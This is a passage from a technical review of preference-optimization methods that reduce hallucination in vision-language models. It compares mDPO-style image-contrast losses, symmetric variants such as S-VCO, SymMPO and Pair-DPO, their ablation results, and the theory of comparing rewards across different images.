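The image term can also make descriptions less complete. When Yang and colleagues removed it from OPA-DPO, coverage on AMBER (the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned) rose from 47.9% to 50.7% at 7B and from 48.3% to 53.1% at 13B. This loss isn't inevitable, since MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.0% to 55.7%, while PEA-DPO lowered it to 46.7%. But 22.5% of AMBER descriptions still contained a hallucination with MFPO, compared with 10.3% with PEA-DPO. The two methods seem to strike different balances between coverage and hallucination.

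### Image pairs without response pairs

Image-DPO drops the response loss and the anchor. It also needs no human preferences, because the model produces its own training data:

1. The model looks at a photo from a public collection and writes instructions for an image generator or editor.
2. The generator or editor turns these into new pictures.
3. The same model writes questions and answers about each new picture.
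4. The pipeline blurs, pixelates or edits the picture several times. Each result becomes a rejected image for the same question and answer.

Nobody checks the answers in step 3 against the image, so training on image pairs can make an answer depend more on the image but can't correct it. If the model writes "three apples" where there are four, the loss still trains it to give that wrong count a higher probability with the true image than with the altered one.

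Luo and colleagues tested the method on ViLP, their own set of 300 questions with three pictures each. The obvious answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other two, as with a ring-shaped soccer ball. They also trained a control, Text-DPO, on good and bad answers from the same generation process, and trained a second version of it on the corrupted images.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP, misleading hint in the question | ViLP, no hint | MM-Vet |
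|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.7 | 37.7 | 31.1 |
| Text-DPO | 31.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Text-DPO on corrupted images | 31.0 | 37.5 | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.2 | 39.3 | 32.3 |

The ViLP scores cover the 600 pictures for which the obvious answer is wrong. The comparison is a good control because it shows that extra exposure to damaged images doesn't explain the gain. The gain is small, since Image-DPO beat the better control by 2.8 points, or 17 answers out of 600. In the same comparison, V-DPO scored no better with the hint than the untrained model.

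Another model, Cambrian-8B, gained more, and its score with the hint rose from 8.7 to 20.8. Part of the rise may come from following the answer format more often, because ViLP counts only one-word answers and, before training, the model did not follow the instruction to give one in 62% of cases.

Image-DPO lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that mention an object absent from the image from 49.1% to 45.0%. MFPO's version without response pairs achieved a far larger reduction. The two methods differ in their anchor, answers and rejected images, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The anchor and the human-corrected descriptions in RLHF-V seem most likely to matter.

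### A target margin in place of the sigmoid

PEA-DPO changes the loss function on both kinds of pair. It requires the average log-probability per token to be 1.5 higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, and 4.5 higher under the true image than under the masked one.

The table shows how strongly each loss still pushes to widen the gap between the two images as that gap grows. The example is a 10-token answer for which the starting model already has a gap of 10, or 1 per token. At $\beta=0.1$ and this answer length, both losses multiply the gradient by another 0.1, so the columns are comparable before PEA-DPO applies its overall weight of 0.2.

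| Gap in the trained model | Gap per token | Push from the sigmoid loss | Push from the target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.02 | 0 |

The gradient of the sigmoid loss starts shrinking early but never reaches zero, while the target-margin loss keeps its full gradient until the gap reaches a fixed point, after which the gradient is zero. Because the target-margin loss uses no reference model, a pair with a gap of 50 in the starting model would begin with a gradient of 0, compared with 0.50 under the sigmoid loss.

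A target of 4.5 is very demanding. A log-probability can't be above zero, so to meet the target the model has to give the answer an average log-probability of −4.5 or lower under the masked image, or a typical probability of about 1% per token. Yet the mask hides only 9% of the picture, and most words in a long description are still true of what remains. Many pairs may never reach the target, and for those the loss keeps pushing the model towards it throughout training. Pairs that do reach it may teach the model to treat a nearly correct description as nonsense, which could be one reason for PEA-DPO's lower coverage. However, Feng and colleagues found that PEA-DPO's descriptions on Object HalBench mentioned 52.3% of the objects present, compared with 43.3% for OPA-DPO.

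The component ablation removes whole terms, so it doesn't show whether the target margins, the length normalization or the lack of a reference model contributed to the results.

### Visual guidance inside the reward

Where mDPO adds a loss term, V-DPO changes the objective from which DPO is derived. Xie and colleagues start from the usual goal, a high reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model, and add a bonus for answers that depend on the image:

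$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,q)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The last term is large when the model's answers with the image differ from its answers without it. Treating the text-only distribution as fixed and solving for the reward, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO, gives

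$$\hat r_{\text{V-DPO}}=\hat r_\theta(m,q,y)-\alpha\,\ell_\theta(y),$$

where $\ell_\theta(y)$ is, as before, what the image adds to the answer's log-probability.

Because of the minus sign, V-DPO needs a larger gap than mDPO to reach the same loss. On an image pair, the text-only probabilities cancel, leaving $(\beta-\alpha)G_\theta-\beta G_{\text{ref}}$ inside the sigmoid. In the earlier example, the gap grew from 2 to 9. With $\beta=0.1$, the value inside the sigmoid is 0.7 for mDPO but only 0.25 for V-DPO with $\alpha=0.05$. The gap would have to reach 18 for V-DPO's value to be 0.7.

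In practice, Xie and colleagues apply the handicap to the model's next-token predictions and normalize the result. Suppose the image raises the probability of "rocks" from 0.1 to 0.9, with "cake" as the only alternative. If $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, the handicapped probability is 0.5. The gradient that raises the score of "rocks" is proportional to one minus its probability, and the handicap increases that factor from 0.1 to 0.5. Words that depend on the image get a stronger update, while words that are equally likely without it get the same update as before.

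Because V-DPO changes the reward, it also affects training on response pairs, whereas mDPO's image term has no effect on them. V-DPO can use the same loss for response pairs, image pairs or a mixture of both. To build the mixture, Xie and colleagues used a language model to propose an unexpected replacement for an object in a picture and an image generator to paint it in. They kept an edited picture only if it and its caption matched each other better than they matched any similar picture or caption.

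V-DPO's measured benefit over DPO on the same data is small. With the synthetic pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER was 30.8% after V-DPO and 33.6% after DPO, while its object coverage was 49.1% after V-DPO and 50.2% after DPO. On HallusionBench, DPO's accuracy on individual questions was 0.2 points higher, while V-DPO led by 0.2 and 0.6 points on two scores that group the questions by wording or by figure. With RLHF-V, which has only response pairs, both methods had a hallucination rate of 27.3%. The handicap may therefore need image pairs to have much effect, and even with them the 2.8-point difference is not far outside the noise of a test on about a thousand images.

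Reinforcement learning can use such a divergence directly. Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (2025) compares the model's outputs under the true image with those under a masked one and encourages them to differ. With the true image first, as in V-DPO's objective, the divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m_w,q)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m_l,q)$ over answers $y$ that the model samples under the true image. The image-contrast term uses the same gap, but computes it for a fixed answer that someone has marked as right for one of the images. The sampled answers have no such marking, and a wrong answer that depends heavily on the picture raises the divergence as much as a right one, so a separate reward has to favor correct answers. The divergence also has no sigmoid to reduce the push as the gap grows, and a model could increase it without limit by making its answers ever less probable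 under the masked image.

### Answers that the model would write itself

OPA-DPO keeps mDPO's three terms but changes the answers and the reference model. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly teach a model to give an answer it would almost never write. Suppose training raises such an answer's log-probability from −200 to −180. At $\beta=0.1$ its reward is already 2, and the pair loses most of its weight, but the model is still practically certain not to write the answer. The same problem should affect image pairs, where the model would learn to tell two photos apart using sentences it never writes.

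In their remedy, GPT-4V first corrects the errors in the model's own answers, changing as little as possible. They then train the model for two epochs on these corrected answers and the dataset's preferred answers, and use the result as both the reference model and the starting point for preference training. The table shows the two steps separately.

| Training | 7B, AMBER hallucination rate | 13B, AMBER hallucination rate | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, Object HalBench |
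|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% | 55.7% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 27.5% | 23.0% | 32.7% |
| Both | 11.6% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 16.3% |

Preference training works without the fine-tuning step, so the strict claim that DPO can never learn such answers doesn't hold for this data. On AMBER at 7B, preference training removed 12.1 points without fine-tuning and 11.6 points after it, which suggests that the effects of the two steps roughly add. The 13B model fits the argument better, since preference training removed 4.3 points without fine-tuning and 8.6 after it. Fine-tuning first improved results by about ten points or more in every column.

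The token weights in OPA-DPO matter less. Without them, the AMBER hallucination rate rose by 1.0 point at 7B and 1.8 points at 13B.

### Choosing among them

The methods differ in data, starting model and rejected image, so we can't rank the losses by their best scores. The ablations still provide some evidence for particular choices.

For most uses, mDPO's three terms with equal weights and an anchor at 0 are a sensible start, because changing the weights had little effect on MFPO's results. Extra weight on changed words is worth adding when the two answers differ in only a few places, as in RLHF-V, and it reuses log-probabilities that the training code has already computed. CHiP's token-level term had a smaller effect than this weighting and needs the reference model's full predictions at every position, which take much more storage.

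If the preferred answers come from people or a stronger model, a short round of fine-tuning before preference training is the change in this group with the best evidence. It requires little beyond the corrected answers.

PEA-DPO's loss is useful when memory or time is limited, since it needs three forward passes per example instead of mDPO's six. Its drawback is that it has two target margins that depend on the rejected images. Anyone considering a target of 4.5 should first compute the gap per token in the starting model, then choose a target that a correct model could plausibly reach.

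V-DPO suits a dataset that mixes response pairs and image pairs, but it requires extra passes with a blank image, and its advantage over DPO is small. Image-DPO can be used when there are no preferred and rejected answers. It is also the cleanest way to measure the effect of training on a given set of image pairs, because its loss has no other term that could explain the result.

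## Variants that give each image its own correct answer

A two-sided objective removes the incentive for the style shortcut by adding a second answer that is correct for the altered image. In the dog example, the edited photo shows a black dog, and its answer is "a black dog on a sofa". Each photo is then the preferred image for its own answer and the rejected image for the other.

### What swapping the roles prevents

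Let $m_1$ be the original photo and $y_1$ its answer ("brown"), and let $m_2$ be the edited photo and $y_2$ its answer ("black"). Let $R_{ij}$ be the implicit reward of answer $y_j$ under image $m_i$. A loss can compare these four rewards across images for a fixed answer, or across answers for a fixed image.

The table covers two models. The first has learned only to detect edits. It lowers the log-probability of every answer by 20 under the edited photo, so at $\beta=0.1$ its rewards are $R_{11}=R_{12}=0$ and $R_{21}=R_{22}=-2$. The second has learned to match each answer to its own photo, and its rewards are $R_{11}=R_{22}=1$ and $R_{12}=R_{21}=-1$.

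| Loss term | Should be larger | Before training | Detects edits | Connects answers with photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image contrast, "brown" | $R_{11}$ over $R_{21}$ | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Image contrast, "black" | $R_{22}$ over $R_{12}$ | 0.693 | 2.127 | 0.127 |
| Response pair, original photo | $R_{11}$ over $R_{12}$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Response pair, edited photo | $R_{22}$ over $R_{21}$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
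| Anchor, original photo | $R_{11}$ over 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Anchor, edited photo | $R_{22}$ over 0 | 0.693 | 2.127 | 0.313 |

mDPO uses only the first, third and fifth rows. Detecting edits lowers their sum from 2.079 to 1.513, so the shortcut pays. With both image-contrast terms, the shortcut raises their sum from 1.386 to 2.254. The same holds for a shift of any size, because whatever it adds to one difference it subtracts from the other, and the loss rises faster on the losing side than it falls on the winning side. The response-pair terms neither reward nor punish the shortcut, since each of them compares two answers under one photo.

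A model could still reach the numbers in the last column without looking at the dog, by matching edited-looking photos with edited-sounding answers. This would work if a rewriting model wrote all the second answers in a recognizable style, or if those answers tended to name unlikely things, such as a cake made of rocks. To avoid a recognizable style, the pipeline in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* changes only the necessary words, and Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase both answers. Neither precaution makes unlikely content less conspicuous. The shortcut requires signs of editing in both the photos and the answers, so if a text classifier can't tell first answers from second ones, that is good evidence that the model can't use it.

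### S-VCO: measuring both images against no image

Wu and colleagues started from an odd observation. They took 1,000 captions, each with a matching photo and a contradicting one, and measured how predictable the captions were to a model before any preference training. On average the captions were most predictable with no image at all and least predictable with the matching photo. Their method, S-VCO, therefore uses the reward without an image as a midpoint. Writing $R_{01}$ for the reward of $y_1$ given the question alone, the two terms for the first answer are

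$$\mathcal L_{\text{attend}}(m_1,y_1)=-\log\sigma(R_{11}-R_{01}),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{reject}}(m_2,y_1)=-\log\sigma(R_{01}-R_{21}).$$

The attend term trains the model to make the answer more probable with the matching image than with no image, relative to the same gap in the reference model. It contains $\beta[\ell_\theta(y_1)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_1)]$, the quantity that a black rejected image approximates. The reject term trains the model to make the answer less probable with the contradicting image than with no image, again relative to the reference.

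If $a$ and $b$ are the two differences, then $a+b=R_{11}-R_{21}$, which is the difference inside the basic image-contrast term. The sum of the two losses is

$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b)=\log\big(1+e^{-a}+e^{-b}+e^{-(a+b)}\big),$$

while the basic term is $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$. The extra $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ keep the loss high unless both differences are large. Take a model whose rewards are 0 with the matching image, 0 with no image and −4 with the contradicting one. Its basic loss is only 0.018, but its S-VCO loss is 0.711, because the matching image has gained nothing. With rewards of 2, 0 and −2, the basic loss is the same and the S-VCO loss falls to 0.254.

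The full objective adds the swapped half:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{S-VCO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{attend}}(m_1,y_1)+\mathcal L_{\text{reject}}(m_2,y_1)+\mathcal L_{\text{attend}}(m_2,y_2)+\mathcal L_{\text{reject}}(m_1,y_2).$$

S-VCO has no response-pair term and no anchor. Lowering all three rewards of an answer by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so S-VCO doesn't prevent correct answers from losing probability. The loss uses each answer's log-probability with each of the two images and with no image, which takes six passes through each model, or twelve in all. Applying the basic image-contrast term in both directions takes eight.

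To test the symmetry, Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on their MVC dataset in three ways: with the full loss, with only its first half, and with ordinary supervised learning on both image-answer pairs. Each version's average is its mean relative improvement over the starting model across nine scores.

| Training | Average improvement | MMHalBench grade | MMHalBench hallucination rate | MMVP |
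|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.74 | 46% | 69.0 |
| S-VCO | +8.59% | 3.28 | 35% | 73.0 |
| First half only | +5.98% | 3.16 | 39% | 71.7 |
| Supervised, both pairs | −1.96% | 2.68 | 46% | 67.7 |

Most of the improvement remains without the swapped half. The symmetric version is still 2.6 points better, but more than half of that gap comes from the two MMHalBench scores, where the versions differ by 0.12 in the grade and about four hallucinated answers out of 96. The one-sided version also trains on half as many comparisons, none of which include the second answer. Training it on twice as many pairs would show how much of the gap comes from blocking a shortcut and how much from extra training signal.

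Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 4,000 of their chart pairs. The model trained with the full loss scored 69.3 on CharXiv, and the one trained with the one-sided version scored 68.4. On ChartQA, which also asks questions about real charts, they scored 86.4 and 86.0. Plotting code draws both charts in a pair, so the model should have little editing style to detect, and symmetry should help only a little.

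Their supervised runs also help explain the bottom row of the table. Training on the 4,000 original charts alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CharXiv score from 61.4 to 65.9. Adding the 4,000 edited charts with their answers gave 65.1, while training on the same pairs with response and image-contrast losses gave 68.9. The edited charts therefore added little as extra examples but helped when the loss compared them with the originals.

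### SymMPO: comparing two answers under each image

SymMPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, no longer holds the answer fixed. It compares both answers under the first image, then compares them under the second with the preference reversed:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(R_{11}-R_{12})-\log\sigma(R_{22}-R_{21}).$$

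Each half of SymMPO's loss is an ordinary DPO loss in which the rejected answer is the correct answer for the other image. SymMPO uses this form partly because the partition function then cancels, as it does in DPO.

The two differences add up to $R_{11}+R_{22}-R_{12}-R_{21}$, as do the fixed-answer differences, $R_{11}-R_{21}$ and $R_{22}-R_{12}$. Both forms therefore reward a model for connecting each answer with its own image, but they differ in what else they penalize.

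| What training changes | Two fixed-answer terms | SymMPO's pair loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers become less probable under one image | Loss rises | No effect |
| One answer becomes more probable under both images | No effect | Loss rises |
| Each answer becomes more probable under its own image | Loss falls | Loss falls |

SymMPO's main advantage is that it trains the choice the model has to make in use, such as between "brown" and "black" for a given photo. A single image-contrast term can fall without improving that choice. The drawback of SymMPO is that differences in wording no longer cancel within each comparison. If $y_1$ is the more fluent answer, a model can satisfy the first half by learning to prefer fluent text, and only the second half counteracts this. Zhang and colleagues raise this point in favor of fixed-answer pairs, which neither reward nor penalize a medical base rate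 that is the same for both images.

SymMPO has a further term aimed at such general preferences, the margin-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big[(R_{11}-R_{12})-(R_{22}-R_{21})\Big]^2.$$

The argument for this term is that similar images should produce similar margins. Rearranging the bracket gives $(R_{11}+R_{21})-(R_{12}+R_{22})$, the total reward of the first answer across both images minus that of the second. The term therefore penalizes any image-independent preference for one answer that training has added.

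The factor $1/\beta^2$ appears because the published formula uses plain log ratios here, without $\beta$. If training favors $y_1$ over $y_2$ by 20 in log-probability under both images, the two margins are 20 and −20. At the published weight of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.16. If the code kept $\beta=0.1$ in the rewards, the penalty would be 0.0016, which is negligible.

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SymMPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}+0.0001\,\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}+\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}},$$

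where the DPO term uses a separate, hallucinated answer to the first image and the anchor term covers the correct answers to both images. The ablation, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, removes one term at a time.

| Version | MMHalBench grade | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | AMBER, yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |
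| No pair loss | 2.53 | 50.0% | 18.1% | 81.7% |
| No margin consistency | 2.40 | 54.2% | 21.1% | 82.0% |
| No anchors | 2.39 | 59.4% | 21.6% | 79.5% |

The evidence for the pair loss is mixed. Removing it slightly reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object, but raised the share of object mentions that were wrong from 9.7% to 10.6%. It also lowered the MMHalBench grade by 0.36, but removing the margin term lowered the grade even more. That is surprising for a term with so small a weight, and suggests that MMHalBench exaggerates the differences. On AMBER's yes-or-no part, which has far more questions, the benefit of either term was less than one point.

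IC-VCO also compares two answers, but it shows the model both images in one prompt, with an instruction to answer about the first or the second. Changing the instruction reverses the preferred answer. People will usually give the trained model a single image, so the method adds the ordinary single-image comparison. A linking term pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image preference whenever the two-image preference is correct and more confident. In the ablation in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, the full method averaged 63.35 over five tests, compared with 62.69 without the single-image comparison and 63.04 without the linking term. Anchors still helped even though each image had its own correct answer. Removing them lowered the average to 61.15, the largest drop from removing any part, as was also the case for SymMPO on AMBER.

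### Pair-DPO: real slides with opposite findings

Zhang and colleagues use tissue slides with opposite findings, which hospitals already have, instead of edited images. For example, one breast cancer patient's pathology report records necrosis as present and another's records it as absent, so the same question has a different documented answer for each slide. Editing the slides would be difficult because each can hold billions of pixels and reaches the model as thousands of separate tiles. A convincing edit would have to change a graded pattern, such as dying tissue or a tumor's grade, consistently across many of those tiles, and the result would be hard to verify.

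Their loss, Pair-DPO, is mDPO's image-contrast term used in both directions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Pair-DPO}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(R_{11}-R_{21})-\tfrac12\log\sigma(R_{22}-R_{12}).$$

They set $\beta$ to 1, ten times the usual value. The answers are short multiple-choice options, and a high $\beta$ also suited the single-letter answers in Cosgrove and colleagues' audio experiments.

The pairs come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumor data. Both slides in a pair show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital, but from different patients. Staining and scanners differ between hospitals, and a linear classifier can identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features the model receives. Matching the hospital prevents the model from using those differences to tell the two slides apart.

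Training starts from a model that has already had supervised training on the same collection and runs for 2,000 steps. About a quarter of the steps use a pair and combine Pair-DPO, at a weight of 5, with supervised training on both correct answers as an anchor. The remaining steps use ordinary questions.

Zhang and colleagues compared Pair-DPO with supervised training alone and with mDPO-style pairs, in which the rejected slide is the original with relevant tiles removed. Their main score, evidence-weighted accuracy, is the accuracy with the slide multiplied by the fraction of the gap between blank-image accuracy and 100% that the slide closes. For example, Pair-DPO's model answers 57.8% of the harder questions correctly with a blank image and 67.4% with the slide, which closes 23% of the gap and gives a score of 15.3. "Sensitivity" is how far the answer probabilities move when the slides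 in a test pair are swapped, and "right direction" is how often a changed answer follows the finding, with 50% expected by chance.

| Training | Evidence-weighted accuracy | Right direction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.6 | 60.5% | 0.084 |
| Supervised and mDPO pairs | 13.9 | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| Supervised and real pairs | 15.3 | 65.5% | 0.108 |
| mDPO pairs only | 13.9 | 57.7% | 0.067 |
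| Real pairs only | 16.7 | 64.8% | 0.190 |

Training on real pairs clearly makes the model respond more to a change of slide. The confidence intervals for sensitivity don't overlap with those of the corresponding mDPO or supervised runs. It is less certain that the model also reads the slides better, because the intervals for the other two scores overlap widely. Training on mDPO pairs alone lowered sensitivity to real changes below its starting value of 0.072, which fits the worry that a model can learn to detect missing tiles.

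These runs don't isolate the effect of symmetry, because the second slide in an mDPO pair is produced differently from the one in a real pair and also has no correct answer of its own. A run on real pairs with only the first half of the loss would separate the effects of these two differences.

The same loss also works on ordinary photos. Zhang and colleagues applied it to eight models using NaturalBench, a collection of photo pairs in which people have verified that the same question has a different answer for each photo. Its main score counts a group of two questions about two photos only if all four answers are right. Supervised training on the pairs raised that score by 5.1 to 10.0 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Supervised training did far better here than in Wu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a NaturalBench answer is a yes, a no or one of two options, so the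 whole loss falls on the word that differs between the photos. Supervised training gives every word equal weight, and a sentence in MVC may list a woman's skirt, shirt, apron and shoes when only her hair color differs.

### The price of a second answer

A one-sided pair has to meet two conditions, that the answer is true of the first image and false of the second. A two-sided pair has to meet four, because the second answer must also be true of its own image and false of the other. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently, about 90% of one-sided pairs are sound but only about 81% of two-sided ones. The additional errors are also worse, because a wrong second answer directly trains the model to make a false statement about an image.

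SymMPO can introduce such errors because it bases its preferred answers on machine-written captions, which may get small details wrong. The SymMPO paper gives the captions' weakness on fine detail as a possible reason why both SymMPO and mDPO did worse than plain DPO on Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions.

Answers paired with real images can also be wrong. A pathology report describes the whole specimen, while a slide shows only one section of it. The report may therefore list necrosis that the slide doesn't show, and Pair-DPO then trains the model to answer that it is present.

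Because the second image needs its own correct answer, some of the rejected images that are easiest to make are also unsuitable. A black rectangle shows nothing useful to describe, and black was the only kind of second image with which SymMPO did worse than mDPO. Heavy noise and tight crops cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The supply of suitable real pairs can also be a limit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, sensitivity was still rising when they had used every available pair, although training on even a tenth of the pairs beat supervised training alone.

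Two-sided training is therefore most attractive where the altered image's correct answer is easy to obtain and reliable, as with charts drawn by code and mirrored photos. VQA v2, a large public dataset, already pairs many of its questions with two similar photos that have different answers.

For other images, training can mix one-sided and two-sided pairs, leaving out the swapped term wherever the second answer is doubtful. The shortcut of detecting edits then lowers the loss again, but only up to a point. With equal numbers of one-sided and two-sided pairs, a model that only detects edits minimizes the fixed-answer losses by lowering its rewards under edited images by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. At $\beta=0.1$ that is a drop of about 7 in log-probability, whereas with one-sided pairs alone every further drop would lower the loss.

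## Whether rewards can be compared across two images

The image-contrast term takes its formula from DPO, but DPO's derivation compares two answers to the same input. The SymMPO and IC-VCO papers object that the derivation no longer holds when the image changes. The objection is algebraically correct, but it is less clear that the error does much harm in training.

### The term that doesn't cancel

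DPO starts from a reward $r(m,q,y)$ and looks for the model that earns the most reward without moving too far from the reference model. As Rafailov and colleagues showed, that model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid m,q)=\frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(m,q)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its sum runs over every possible answer, so computing it exactly is out of the question. Solving for the reward gives

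$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}+\beta\log Z(m,q).$$

Two answers to the same image and question have the same $\beta\log Z$, which disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. With two images it stays:

$$r(m_w,q,y_w)-r(m_l,q,y_w)=u+c,\qquad c=\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}.$$

Here $u$ is the difference of implicit rewards from the image-contrast term. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives the loss $-\log\sigma(u+c)$, while mDPO and its successors use $-\log\sigma(u)$.

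The quantity $\beta\log Z$ lies between the average reward of the reference model's answers and the highest reward any answer can receive. The leftover $c$ is thus roughly how much better one can answer the question with the true image than with the rejected one.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the only possible answers are "brown" and "black", and the reference model gives each a probability of 50% whatever the image. The right color gets a reward of 1 and the wrong color gets 0. With a blank image, both get 0.

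| Image | Reward of "brown" | $\beta\log Z$ | Reward minus $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a brown dog | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Edited photo with a black dog | 0 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Blank image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual loss is exact when the edited photo is the rejected image, because $c$ is then zero. But $c$ is 0.93, nearly the whole difference in reward, when the blank image is rejected instead.

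### What the leftover does to training

For a fixed reward, $c$ doesn't depend on the parameters in training. An appendix to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* uses this to compare the gradients of the two losses:

$$-\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla_\theta u\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u.$$

The update points in the same direction with or without the offset $c$, and only its weight differs. At the margin of 0.7 from the earlier worked example, the usual weight is 0.33. An offset of +2 would change it to 0.06, and an offset of −2 to 0.79. Dropping $c$ therefore can't turn a helpful update on one pair into a harmful one, but it can change which pairs contribute most to a batch's update. The pair with the offset of −2 should count about twelve times as much as the pair with +2, but the usual loss counts them equally.

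These offsets are large. An offset of 2 means that the best available answers under the two images differ in reward by about 2, enough for a judge to prefer the higher-reward answer 88% of the time. The SymMPO paper concludes that dropping $c$ makes models attend too much to uninformative images and reason too little about complex ones, but it gives no estimate of $c$ for real pairs. The toy example supports the claim about uninformative images, since the blank image has a positive offset and so should get less weight than the usual loss gives it.

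Omitting the offset $c$ would do more damage if the preferences were noisy. If people chose the true photo over the blank image 73% of the time, as a reward difference of 1 predicts, the full loss would be lowest at $u=0.07$ and the usual one at $u=1$. To reach $u=1$, the model would have to lower the probability of "brown" under the blank image from 50% to about 0.005%, becoming almost certain that a dog it can't see is black. But in the training pairs the true image is always preferred, so neither loss reaches a minimum at any finite $u$, and both keep pushing the model towards that certainty. Restoring $c$ would slow the push but not stop it.

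Luo and colleagues had already kept both partition functions in their derivation of Image-DPO. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex,

$$-\log\sigma(u+c)\le-\tfrac12\log\sigma(2u)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(2c).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second-to-last term is half the image-contrast loss with $\beta$ doubled. Minimizing the usual loss therefore minimizes an upper bound on the full loss.

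This answers the objection only weakly. Luo and colleagues' proposition leaves out the constant and the factor of one half, and without them the inequality can fail. At $u=2$ and $c=-2$, the full loss is 0.693 but their image-contrast loss is only 0.018. With both restored, the bound at this point is 2.02, and training can't bring it below 2.01, although the full loss can fall to zero. The bound confirms that training pushes each pair in the right direction, which the gradients show more simply, but it doesn't show that the pairs get the right weights.

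### A reward with nothing left over

The SymMPO paper treats $Z$ as constant during training, while *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* calls it "policy-dependent". Response pairs don't determine the value of $Z$.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the input. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices between answers to one input and lead to the same best model. Every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for which $Z=1$ on every input. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states the same limit for text, that the data identify reward differences between answers to one prompt but identify absolute rewards only up to a term that depends on the prompt.

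If $Z=1$ everywhere, $c$ is zero and the image-contrast loss follows exactly. In ordinary DPO, choosing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences can be modeled. With two images it does, because adding 2 to every reward for one photo leaves the choice between answers unchanged but alters the predicted choice between photos. The image-contrast term therefore assumes that preferences between images depend on the normalized reward, shown in the last column of the table. Under this assumption, each answer is judged relative to the other possible answers about the same image.

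Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) make this assumption deliberately in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. Their method trains policies, for example for robots, on comparisons between stretches of behavior that may start in different situations. They assume that people judge by advantage, which measures how an action compares with what the best policy would achieve from the same situation. For the best policy, the advantage is proportional to the log-probability of the action, so no partition function remains. They prove that with unlimited preferences of this kind, training recovers the best policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a penalty for leaving a reference model, as in DPO. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, its advantage is $r-\beta\log Z$, which equals the implicit reward of the best model.

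Hejna and colleagues' argument for advantage doesn't apply easily to pictures. They point out that two failed attempts to reach a goal can earn the same total reward even if one moved towards the goal and the other away from it, but an answer about a photo has no such path. In the toy example, advantage predicts that people prefer the brown-dog photo to the edited one 73% of the time, but to the blank image only 52% of the time, because nothing better could be said about a blank image. Both pairs have the same label in the training data, though. The assumption that rewards can be compared across images is therefore most doubtful for blank images, and it matters least when the edited photo is as easy to answer about as the original.

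People can at least compare responses to different inputs. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two responses to different instructions and asked which better answered its own instruction. Pairs of annotators agreed on 62% of summary comparisons and 68.8% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 69% and 70.1% when both responses answered the same instruction. A model trained on comparisons across instructions had a win rate 5.2 percentage points higher than a DPO model's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogues. The training loss also includes the probability the model assigns to each instruction. That term has no direct counterpart for images, because vision-language models of this kind assign probabilities to text but not to the images they receive.

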